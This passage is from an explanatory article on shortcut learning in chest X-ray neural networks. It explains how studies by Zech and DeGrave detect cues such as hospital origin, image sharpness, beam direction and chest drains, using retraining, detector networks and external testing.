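When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network scored about the same at home and in Indiana. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better at home but not in Indiana. They may even have done worse there, but the margins of error are wide enough that the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 could be partly chance.

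This result measures how much of the apparent accuracy came from the shortcut, which no heatmap could do. But the retrained network is a different network, so the experiment is more about the training data and method than about any finished product. The developer must also know what the cue is and have a record of which patients have it.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the data without retraining the diagnostic network. It uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each detect a particular cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 X-rays from the others, the cue is available as a shortcut. The test found that sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but that neither was in three collections curated by medical professionals.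 Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, so LIME's superpixels show them poorly.

### Testing where the cue is absent

The last test is to try the network on patients for whom the shortcut doesn't work. Sometimes this needs no new data. When Zech and colleagues evaluated their network on each training hospital separately, its score fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other. Anyone who knows which hospital each scan came from can do the same.

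Testing at a new hospital covers more possible shortcuts at once, including ones nobody suspects, but it measures the drop in performance without identifying the cause. A score can also fall because the new patients are less ill or because the hospital defines the disease differently, so DeGrave and colleagues had to rule out other explanations before attributing the drop to shortcuts.

A good score at other hospitals doesn't rule out a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had never seen. If sicker patients everywhere tend to be X-rayed in bed, with the beam from the front, a network can use that shortcut at every hospital and pass every external test. Chest drains are a similar shortcut, because most hospitals use them. Zech and colleagues warn that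 a network that relies on drains to detect a collapsed lung might miss one in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains. Detecting this problem requires a test set of X-rays taken before treatment, whichever hospital they come from.
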